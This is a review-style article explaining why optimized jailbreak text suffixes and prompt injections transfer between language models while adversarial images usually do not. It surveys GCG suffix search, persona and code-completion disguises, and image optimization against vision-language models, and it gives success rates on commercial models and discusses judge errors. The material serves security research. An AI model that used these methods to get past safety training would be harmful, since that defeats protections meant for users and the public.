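# Why adversarial text transfers between AI models when adversarial images, audio and soft prompts often do not

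## What it means for an attack to transfer

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model handles it wrongly. In the classic case, noise too faint for a person to notice makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Attackers find many jailbreaks by automatic search on a model whose internals they can inspect. Sometimes the resulting input also works on a model that wasn't used in the search, and the attack is then said to transfer. Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker develop an exploit on a freely downloadable model and use it on a commercial one whose internals are closed.

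*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a puzzle about when attacks transfer. Noise that fools one image classifier often fools others, and text suffixes that researchers optimized on open language models in 2023 also jailbroke commercial chatbots. But two groups, working independently, could not get optimized images to transfer a jailbreak between vision-language models, which read images and text and write text. These models had looked like an easy target because an attacker can adjust an image far more finely than a sentence. One of the groups tried more than 40 models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception, but *Jailbreak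 Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still lists poor transfer among the main limits of jailbreak images.

Adversarial text does not transfer reliably either. The best text jailbreak compared in the survey *SoK* (2026) succeeded on average about 43% of the time on models other than its source. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues gave small models the same data and the same safety training, changing only the random seed of the first training phase. The same jailbreak template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs. The difference to be explained between text and images is therefore one of degree, though it is large.

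### Source, target and universality

An attacker optimizes an attack on a source model and then tries it on a target model. Optimization usually requires white-box access to the source, meaning its weights and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack direct if the two models are the same and a transfer attack if they differ. In a strict transfer attack, the target contributes nothing to the optimization. The cross-model results of Zhang and colleagues don't meet this definition because their method used data from the target models.

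Universality is a separate property from transfer. A universal attack is one input that works with many different requests on the same model, while a transferable attack works on different models. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, a single optimized image made the attacked model answer a wide range of harmful requests, including some not used in the optimization, but the same image and requests had almost no effect on other models. An attack can also transfer without being universal. For example, a suffix written for one request may work on five models but fail with any other request.

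### How a string, an image and a sound enter a model

When someone types a request, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on that list. The model looks up each number in its embedding table, which holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes how each layer updates the vector at every position using that vector and the ones before it, and how the final vector at the last position gives the probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

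An image goes through more steps than text before it reaches the language model's layers. Software first resizes the pixel grid to the format the model expects. A vision encoder, a network usually trained separately, then divides the image into patches and computes a feature vector for each. The projector, a small trained component, maps those features to vectors of the same length as the language model's text embeddings. The layers then process the image vectors alongside the text. The open model LLaVA, for example, connects the encoder CLIP to the language model Vicuna in this way.

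Models process audio in mostly the same way. A recording is a sequence of amplitude values, thousands per second. Many systems convert it into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. An audio encoder computes features from the spectrogram, and a projector passes them to the language model.

A soft prompt is a set of vectors that the attacker optimizes and inserts where the token embeddings would go, at the same point where projected images and sounds arrive. The vectors need not match any row of the embedding table, so usually no string corresponds to them and nobody can type them into a chat window. A soft prompt also fits only models with the same embedding length, so Gupta and colleagues had to group their language models by embedding length before testing transfer.

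| Stage | Kind of value | Does it differ between models? |
|---|---|---|
| String of characters | Discrete | No |
| Token numbers | Discrete | Often; model families use different tokenizers |
| Token embeddings | Continuous vectors from a finite table | Yes |
| Soft prompt | Continuous | Yes; its coordinates belong to one model |
| Pixels or sound samples | Discrete, but in steps so fine that attackers treat them as continuous | No, apart from resizing or resampling |
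| Encoder features | Continuous | Sometimes; several models may reuse one encoder |
| Projector output | Continuous | Yes; developers usually train a projector for each model |
| Language-model layers | Continuous | Yes, unless the models share a language model |

Images and soft prompts are continuous, so an attacker can follow a gradient to adjust them in thousands of tiny steps. Text is discrete, with no token a tenth of the way from one word to the next, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the result. The distinction is less clear in models that convert image patches or stretches of sound into tokens from a learned list, because the conversion adds a discrete step to otherwise continuous processing.

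### How researchers measure transfer

Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. This rate means little without the rate for the same requests with no attack, because models answer some harmful requests anyway. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with and without known text jailbreaks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points, though three models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. In another evaluation, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, the rate without an attack was much higher, from 31% to 52% depending on the model, partly because many of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

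In a made-up case, an attack succeeds on 90% of requests on its source model and 40% on a target, but the target complies with 30% of the same requests without the attack. The attack therefore gains only 10 points on the target. If the source has the same baseline, the attack gains 60 points there, so a sixth of the gain transfers. With only 50 requests, the 10 points amount to five extra answers, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they optimized an image on one model and tried it on a later checkpoint of the same model. Their score for harmful and helpful answers fell from about 87.5% to about 40%, against a baseline of about 30%.

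All these numbers depend on the judge, which is nowadays usually another language model. Let *a* be the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = (true-positive rate × *a*) + (false-positive rate × (1 − *a*)).

Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of real successes but mislabels 20% of failures as successes. If an attack works 90% of the time on the source model, the measured rate is 83%, which is slightly too low. If it never works on the target, the measured rate is still 20%, entirely from mislabeled failures. Weak judges therefore distort results most where transfer is poorest, because nearly every answer is a failure that the judge can mislabel.

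Subtracting the baseline removes this error only if the judge makes the same mistakes with and without the attack, which is doubtful. A model that refuses a plain request usually uses stock phrases that any judge can detect. Given the same request with a string of gibberish attached, the model may ramble or answer some other question. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases will count either response as a successful attack.

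Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the measured success rate can depend on the judge. They translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, sent them to three models and translated the answers back. Matching refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model applying a written rubric gave 2.7%. When they read the final answers of one model, 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. Unaltered requests, averaged over the three models, scored 12.7% by phrase matching and 8.0% by the rubric. The attack therefore raises the success rate by 83 points under phrase matching and lowers it by 5 under the rubric, so accounting for the baseline does not reconcile the two judges.

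Better judges exist. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced an automated judge of how useful an answer would be to an attacker, and checked it against the median verdict of five people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. Judges that break the decision into parts, including StrongREJECT, wrongly labeled fewer failed attacks as successful than judges that give a single verdict. On a set of answers without outright refusals, more than a third of the attacks that one single-verdict judge labeled successful had failed according to the human labels.

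Even a carefully built judge can make many errors. When checked against human labels, the one that Maple and colleagues used had flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. By the formula above, a judge with those error rates would always give an overall rate of at least 37.9%, yet the benchmark's published rate was 18.65%. The error rates must therefore vary a great deal with the kind of answer, so a single correction factor cannot fix them. A judge can also distort the comparison when it is equally accurate on source and target. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because its errors are more often missed successes on the first model and false alarms on the second.

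The number of tries also affects the measured success rate. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, and many studies count a request as a success if any of several answers passes. An input that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests from Llama 2, a model known for caution, with the randomness set very high. They got at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. A fair comparison therefore gives the unaltered requests as many tries as the attack. Angell and colleagues sample ten answers to every input and keep both the average score and the best one, which separates attacks that work consistently from those that succeeded once by chance.

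### Three goals that look alike

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Transfer experiments cover at least three attacker goals, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

The oldest goal of an attack is to change a classifier's label. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and counted a success when a copy put an altered photograph into the attacker's chosen class. This needs no judge because the copy's label can be compared directly with the attacker's.

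An attacker can also try to make a vision-language model misdescribe an image, for example so that it labels a dog as a cat. This need not involve the model's safety training, because the model is giving a wrong answer to an ordinary question. Cui and colleagues treat this as a separate line of work from jailbreaking.

An attack that overrides a refusal has to do more than one that causes a false description. It must make the model begin an answer that its training discourages, and continue until the answer is of some use. The model may still describe the image correctly. Conversely, a perturbation that makes a model mistake a dog for a cat may leave every refusal in place. False descriptions could therefore transfer between commercial models without contradicting the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues report.

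Jailbreak images that don't transfer differ from transferable noise on classifiers in both the attack's goal and the type of model, so some of the gap in transfer could come from the difficulty of overriding refusals in general. Comparing text jailbreaks with image jailbreaks is cleaner, because the goal stays the same and the main difference is how the attack enters the model.

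## How text suffixes are found and how far they transfer

Much of the belief in transferable text jailbreaks comes from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG automatically searches for a short string of tokens, usually nonsensical, that makes a model comply when a user appends it to a harmful request. Most later researchers who study suffixes either use GCG or compare their own method with it.

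### The search

The attacker first needs a number to minimize. The text of a full harmful answer would make a poor target, because many different answers count as compliance and each request would need its own. Zou and colleagues target only the opening of the reply, a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it:

loss = −log P(compliant opening | request + suffix).

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to begin that way, and a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The restatement matters because a suffix could otherwise produce a "sure" by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. The opening is only a stand-in for the attacker's aim, because a model can produce it and then refuse, as Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*.

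The suffix has a fixed number of positions, each holding one token. The choice at a position can take the form of a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the chosen token has a 1 and all the others a 0. Multiplying this list by the embedding table picks out the chosen token's embedding. Only lists with a single 1 correspond to text, but the multiplication works just as well with fractions, so the attacker can compute the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to every entry. For replacing token *u* with token *v*, the gradient predicts

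change in loss ≈ *g*(*v*) − *g*(*u*).

A single backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position.

The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas a swap changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The loss can curve between those two points, so a swap predicted to lower it by 0.8 might raise it by 0.3. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. At each step, it lists the most promising replacements for every position and draws a random sample from those lists. It then runs the model on each resulting string to get the exact loss and keeps the string with the lowest loss.

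An earlier method, AutoPrompt, is nearly the same as GCG, but at each step it picks in advance which position to change. Because of this difference, AutoPrompt made the open model Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful sentence for 25% of the target sentences, while GCG succeeded on 88%. Two methods that treat the choice of tokens as a continuous problem never succeeded.

Later experiments suggest that the search may not need the gradient. Nurlanov and colleagues swapped tokens at random and kept whichever string had the lowest exact loss. With equal computation and a single suffix per request, their basic version succeeded on 42% of requests on Llama 2, against 45% for GCG, a difference within the margin of error. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr ran a similar comparison for prompt injection in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In prompt injection, an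 attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%. In both tests, most of the success seems to have come from re-evaluating candidates by their exact loss.

To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over several requests. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on the earlier ones. To make the suffix transfer, they also add up the losses over several source models, hoping that a string that works on all of them won't depend on the quirks of any one. Summing the gradients requires the source models to share a tokenizer, because otherwise the entries of their one-hot lists refer to different tokens. A search without gradients can use source models with different tokenizers, since each model can process the candidate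 string with its own. When Nurlanov and colleagues added source models with other tokenizers, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.2% to 22.0%, although more source models might have helped even with a shared tokenizer.

### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna together with two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new harmful requests. On several open models that had played no part in the search, the best suffix succeeded almost every time. The commercial models of the day gave a much wider spread of results:

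| Success rate, % | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain instruction to begin with agreement | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

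The best-known numbers come from the last row, where a request counts as broken if any of four strings breaks it: the three suffixes, or all three joined into one. For PaLM 2, success also meant that at least one of eight sampled answers complied. A single suffix raised the success rate by at most about 46 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 27 on GPT-4. That is still striking for a near-gibberish string that was never tested on either model during the search.

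On Claude 2, all four strings together succeeded on about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT outputs, which could make it a better stand-in for the GPT models than for Claude. Claude's chat interface also appeared to filter some requests before the model saw them, though the programming interface did not. The suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but did slightly worse on GPT-4 than the better Vicuna suffix. With only three suffixes, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the added models and how much from luck in the search.

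Joining the three suffixes into one longer string raised the attack success rate to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but lowered it to 24.2% on GPT-4, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

### A test on thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested the claim of transfer more broadly in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, first released in 2024 as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used GCG with three of the sets of source models from the 2023 work: Vicuna-7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and Vicuna with Guanaco. For each set, they optimized three suffixes and tested them on 13 open models.

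Several details of the design favored the attack. The searches could run for up to 24 hours and took, on average, more than three times as many steps as those of Zou and colleagues. The suffixes were tested on the same 25 requests used in the search, so they did not have to work on new ones. The study measured the gain over the same requests without a suffix and counted any negative gain as zero. But judging the answers with a safety classifier, instead of looking for refusal phrases as the earlier work had, worked against the attack.

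The suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat, Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, which all gave more harmful answers for at least some of the source sets, but OpenChat-3.5 was resistant. The average gain was close to zero for every source set on six models: two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Gemma and two versions of Starling. Two other search methods, one of which writes fluent text, also transferred inconsistently and did particularly badly on the same six models.

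All six of those models were trained with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Their developers used either reinforcement learning from human feedback or a related method, direct preference optimization. Most of the other models had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Meade and colleagues then optimized suffixes on the resistant models themselves. For Llama 2 13B, the average gain was 4 percentage points, even on the model used in the search. Suffixes did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction.

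Fine-tuned models were much less resistant to adversarial suffixes than their refusals of plain harmful requests suggested. Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 2 on answers written by Llama 2 Chat. The fine-tuned model refused such requests almost as reliably as Llama 2 Chat did. But early in a suffix search run directly on each model, the attack's success rate had risen by 40 points or more on the fine-tuned model and had not changed on Llama 2 Chat.

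It is less clear whether preference optimization itself causes the resistance. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, once with direct preference optimization and once with supervised fine-tuning, and GCG broke both versions about equally easily. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited to show a difference. Llama 2 Chat and the other resistant models also differ from the fine-tuned ones in their data and in how much human testing they had, and any of these differences could contribute to the resistance.

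The disagreement with the 2023 paper is smaller than the first title implies. When Meade and colleagues repeated the original setup, including its refusal phrases, they got similar transfer rates on the open models both groups had tested. They found no transfer to Llama 2 7B, for which Zou and colleagues had reported no transfer result. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. The earlier conclusion rested on a set of targets that happened to include many easy ones. Many of the suffixes were still universal, since those that broke a fine-tuned model generally also worked on requests from other benchmarks.

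### Average suffixes and the best suffix

Three suffixes per source set may be too few to refute the 2023 claim, because suffixes from the same search can differ widely in strength. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) finds such variation among 1,200 suffixes, each optimized on Gemma 2 2B for a single request, though most carry over to at least a few of 741 requests. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a GCG suffix optimized on one model and one request can still be universal and transferable. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes for the resistant models, not that none exist.

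For security, the best suffix matters more than the average one, because an attacker can generate thousands and keep the most effective. But the attacker has to find out which one that is, and choosing it based on results from the target would not be a strict transfer attack.

A second reply is that Vicuna is the wrong source. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues optimized 10,000 suffixes for each of four models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). They found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than the reverse. Llama 3.2 is the harder of the two to jailbreak, so perhaps a suffix that gets past a resistant model is stronger in general. But the same asymmetry would appear if Qwen were simply an easy target, and Qwen was also the easiest of the four to break with its own suffixes. *Snare* (2026) gives the first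 explanation some support, because suffixes from Llama 3 8B beat those from Qwen 2.5 and Vicuna on average, across both open and closed targets. However, Meade and colleagues found that suffixes from resistant models transferred no more consistently than the others.

### Transfer to newer models

Some attacks still succeed on GPT-3.5 most of the time. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an 82% success rate there for a single suffix optimized on Vicuna-7B, but much lower rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. Using up to 20 suffixes per request, Nurlanov and colleagues reached 82.9% on GPT-3.5, 51.2% on Gemini Pro 1.5 and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. But in *Snare*, suffixes from the three source models succeeded on GPT-3.5 only 2% to 14% of the time. Suffixes from Vicuna-13B had the lowest rate, even though it is closely related to Vicuna-7B. Differences in search method and number of tries could explain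 much of the spread.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) gave plain requests as many attempts as the attacks and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table shows some of their results for 100 harmful requests. The plain-request rows are the baselines for the attacks below them.

| Input | Tries per request | GPT-3.5, % | GPT-4o, % | Claude Sonnet 4, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
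| Plain request | 15 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| GCG suffixes | 15 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| AmpleGCG suffixes | 15 | 98 | 16 | 5 |
| I-GCG suffixes | 15 | 74 | 8 | 2 |
| Plain request | 5 | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| DAN persona | 5 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Developer-mode persona | 5 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain request | 36 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| Request disguised as code completion | 36 | 100 | 97 | 24 |
| SeqBreak disguise | 36 | 100 | 98 | 60 |

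On GPT-3.5, requests succeeded 56% of the time without a suffix and 99% with one, a large gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. GCG succeeded on eight more requests than the plain wording did on GPT-4o, and on three fewer on Claude Sonnet 4. Adaptive, a suffix attack not included in the table, reached 44% on Claude Sonnet 4 but only 9% on GPT-4o. It places its optimized suffix inside a long handwritten template, and this readable text may explain its higher success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.

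*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reports the highest recent success rate on GPT-4o. They trained a small generator on 1,686 GCG suffixes from three open models, none of which was a target, and sampled many new suffixes for each request. At least one sample succeeded for 45% of requests on GPT-4o and 99% on GPT-3.5. With the same number of samples, the best competing attack had less than half that success rate on GPT-4o, so the generator had learned something that transfers. But with 100 independent samples, each would need only a 0.6% chance of success to produce the 45% rate.

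Hofer and colleagues, who tested the newest targets of this group, took prompt-injection strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. An attack counted as a success if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the planted instruction, so no judge model could distort the rate. Strings optimized for one task worked 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. The rate for strings optimized across many tasks fell less, from 47.5% to 36.0%. Both kinds worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The multi-task strings did somewhat better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 7.7%.

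Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak because the planted instruction may be harmless in itself and the model need not overcome a refusal. GPT-5 was also hard to attack directly, as a method that queried it and refined readable injections succeeded less than 5% of the time. The low transfer rate may therefore reflect how robust GPT-5 is as much as how specific the strings are.

In these measurements, trying only a few suffixes optimized on small open models has almost no effect on recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. The effect is somewhat larger on Gemini models and still large on GPT-3.5 and some open models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and their successors could be more or less vulnerable. The low success rates on closed models also reveal little about why the suffixes fail. As Meade and colleagues note, a company may have patched its model against known suffixes or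 run filters that outsiders can't see. A filter that rejects gibberish would stop a suffix even if the model behind it were as vulnerable as Vicuna.

### Jailbreaks that people can read

Many jailbreaks are written in ordinary language and can be found without gradients. The user asks the model to play a character without rules, presents the request as academic research, or hides it inside a programming exercise. These jailbreaks also transfer, and their transfer is easier to explain. A role-play prompt means roughly the same thing to every model that understands English, and developers train all chat models to follow instructions. If one model stays in character instead of refusing, it is reasonable to try the same prompt on another.

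In Luo and Han's tests, the two disguises in the table work on all three closed models, and at far higher rates than the suffixes do on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On those two models, the well-known personas do worse than a plain request, probably because of safety training against those fixed personas, Luo and Han think. *ADVERSA* (2026) found that the same academic framing broke both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the first message, but it tested only five conversations per model.

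The two kinds of attack overlap. Zou and colleagues noticed that some of their suffixes contained fragments resembling an instruction to repeat the request and begin with agreement. These fragments seemed more common when the search pooled several requests and models. Meade and colleagues show a suffix that includes the name of a film character, and Gemma answers in that character's way of speaking. Models evidently respond to the meaning of some words in suffixes that look like noise. The ordinary wording around the suffix also matters. When GPT-3.5 refused requests, one of the 2023 team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

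Some of the apparent transfer of optimized patterns could therefore be the transfer of crude instructions, though nobody has established how much. This matters for the comparison with images, because an optimized image that looks like noise to a person does not normally contain legible words.

### What an explanation has to fit

The text transfer effect that needs explaining is smaller than its reputation. Some of the headline success rates are for GPT-3.5, which often complied without a suffix, and others count a request as a success if any of many strings works. Measured against a fair baseline, the effect is still real, with a 43-point gain on GPT-3.5, but it varies greatly between pairs of models.

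Because transfer is uneven, the shared form of text can also explain only part of it. The versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat that Meade and colleagues used were built from the same base models and split text into the same tokens. A suffix optimized on one reaches the other unchanged but still fails. A common input format may be necessary for transfer, but the target's later training can apparently cancel any advantage the format gives.

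## Image jailbreaks that fail on other models

Adversarial images jailbreak the model they were optimized against more easily than text does, but unlike adversarial suffixes, they seldom work on other models.

### Early attempts

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) optimized images to make a model more likely to produce 66 hateful sentences. Searching for text with the same effect took about 12 times as much computation and worked less well. They then measured how often each model gave toxic continuations of provocative prompts. On MiniGPT-4, the strongest image raised this rate from 34.8% to 67.2%. Images optimized on MiniGPT-4 raised it from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same frozen language model, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. These figures slightly overstate transfer, because Qi and colleagues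 reported the best of four images for each pair of models. Getting a model to produce toxic language is also easier than getting it to give useful help with a harmful request.

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) set a stricter goal, requiring the model to output one exact sentence whatever the user asked. Images optimized on either LLaVA or BLIP-2 never achieved this on the other model. An image optimized on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA, 80.6% on InstructBLIP and 0% on BLIP-2, even though it was chosen from several runs for having the lowest loss on BLIP-2. That loss did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so the image made the target sentence more likely on BLIP-2. The success rate did not reflect this partial effect because it counted only exact outputs.

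In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) retested both kinds of image on 1,445 harmful questions, with MiniGPT-4 as the source model. For comparison, they included FigStep, which puts the request in the image as readable text and needs no optimization.

| Harmful answers, % | No attack | Qi method | Bailey method | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (source) | 9.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
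| LLaVA 1.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 25.9 |
| Fuyu | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 34.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| CogVLM | 7.0 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4V | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The optimized images raised the success rate by about 25 points on the source model and by at most 2.7 points on any other model. Legible words in an image worked on all the open models, so a harmful request can reach these models through an image. With the same questions and the same judge, a GCG suffix optimized on Guanaco and Vicuna raised the success rate from 8.9% to 24.5% on ChatGLM2, another open model, but only from 0.7% to 2.4% on GPT-4.

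### A larger and more controlled study

The models in these tests differed in many ways at once, so it was unclear which difference made an image fail. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used models from Prismatic, a suite of several dozen vision-language models that Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (*Prismatic VLMs*, 2024) had trained with the same code while varying the encoder, the language model, the data or the training procedure. Schaeffer and colleagues added 18 models of their own, combining six newer language models with three choices of vision encoder, and attacked or tested more than 40 open models in total. The encoders included CLIP, SigLIP and a combination of SigLIP with DINOv2, and the language models included Vicuna and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

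Prismatic models have the same three parts as LLaVA. Karamcheti and colleagues normally keep the encoder frozen and train only the projector and the language model, so two models with the same encoder compute identical features from the same image. When two models are said to have "the same language model", they started from the same weights, but training may have changed those weights differently in each.

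The attacker changes the pixels and leaves all the weights alone. Given pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers, the search minimizes

loss(image) = −Σ log *p*(answer | request, image),

where the sum runs over all the pairs and all the source models, for the same reasons as in the search for suffixes.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the search with three datasets, in case the choice of answers affected transfer. The first, AdvBench, contains the formulaic openings that Zou and colleagues had targeted with their suffixes. The second came from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, and the researchers edited it by hand. Each had 416 pairs of requests and answers for the search and 104 for testing. The third had 48,000 pairs for the search and 12,000 for testing, on 51 harmful topics. Claude 3 Opus wrote its requests, Llama 3 Instruct wrote the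 answers, and Claude then filtered the answers for harmfulness.

The researchers reported two measures of success. The first was the loss on the test pairs, which is quick to compute but does not count harmful answers that differ from the prepared one. For the second, Claude 3 Opus rated the model's actual answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (both harmful and useful to the attacker), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100%. A score of 87.5% therefore means an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, not that 87.5% of attempts succeeded. The researchers also tried two smaller judge models but dropped them because their ratings often conflicted with the researchers' own. The baseline was the score with the starting image, before optimization.

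### Every source fell, and almost nothing transferred

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 models one at a time, starting from random noise or an ordinary photograph. The attack succeeded on every model in fewer than 500 steps. Safety training of the underlying language model did not clearly affect how quickly it succeeded. The attack worked even on models that used Llama 2 Chat, although Meade and colleagues found that GCG suffixes barely worked on the text-only version, even when optimized directly on it. This may be partly because training a language model to read images can undo some of its safety training.

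On every other model, the optimized image did little or no better than the starting image. Images optimized directly against those models jailbroke them easily, so robustness cannot explain the failure to transfer. The failure of text injections on GPT-5 is less informative in this respect, because GPT-5 also resisted direct attack.

Images failed to transfer whether or not the two models had the same encoder or started from the same language model. Some pairs had both in common, such as two Llama 2 7B models with CLIP that differed in their training. When two models share a frozen encoder, the target's projector receives exactly the features that the attacker optimized, but the target still doesn't comply, so the attack must fail somewhere after the encoder.

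Optimizing an image against more models did not make it transfer either. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized one image against each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests not used in the optimization, but it jailbroke no models outside the group. Optimizing against eight models took about as many steps as optimizing against one and reached the same loss. Running the optimization for much longer did not produce transfer.

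A single image can jailbreak all eight models in a group, so the differences between these models do not rule out a shared jailbreak image. But a search that leaves out any one of the eight does not find an image that also works on that model. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that there are so many possible images that searching with eight models does not narrow the choice enough.

### Models that differ in one respect

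The researchers then tested transfer between nearly identical models, where it should be easiest. Four Prismatic models had the same encoder (CLIP), the same starting language model (Vicuna 7B) and the same random starting values in the projector. The first was trained on the instruction data for LLaVA 1.5, and the other three on that data plus one or two further datasets. An image optimized on the first model scored about 87.5% on that model. On the other three, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. If the first model had the same baseline, roughly a third to three-fifths of the gain transferred. A jailbreak image can therefore keep part of its effect on a model whose weights differ because it was trained on additional data.

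The next comparison varied the number of training stages. Many developers first train only the projector of a vision-language model, on captioned images, and then train the projector and the language model together on instructions. Karamcheti and colleagues had found the first stage unnecessary, since models trained without it did slightly better on benchmarks overall and cost 20% to 25% less to train. An image that Schaeffer and colleagues optimized on a one-stage model did not transfer at all to the two-stage version, which had the same encoder and the same starting language model.

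The encoder and the language model stay frozen during the first stage, so when joint training begins, the two-stage model differs from the one-stage model only in its projector. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image features enter the language model plays a critical part in transfer. This fits the earlier results for models with a shared encoder, where the attack also failed somewhere after the encoder.

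The contrast does not completely isolate the projector. The first stage uses 558,000 captioned images that the one-stage model is not trained on, so the two models also differ in their data. The extra data seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models with additional instruction data still allowed partial transfer. The language model could also be responsible, because in the second stage it adapts to a projector with a different starting point and so ends up with different weights. The experiment shows that starting the projector differently and then training normally can be enough to stop transfer, but not whether the image then fails in the projector or in the language model. A cleaner test would train the one-stage model again with new random values in the projector and everything else unchanged, but Schaeffer and colleagues report no such test.

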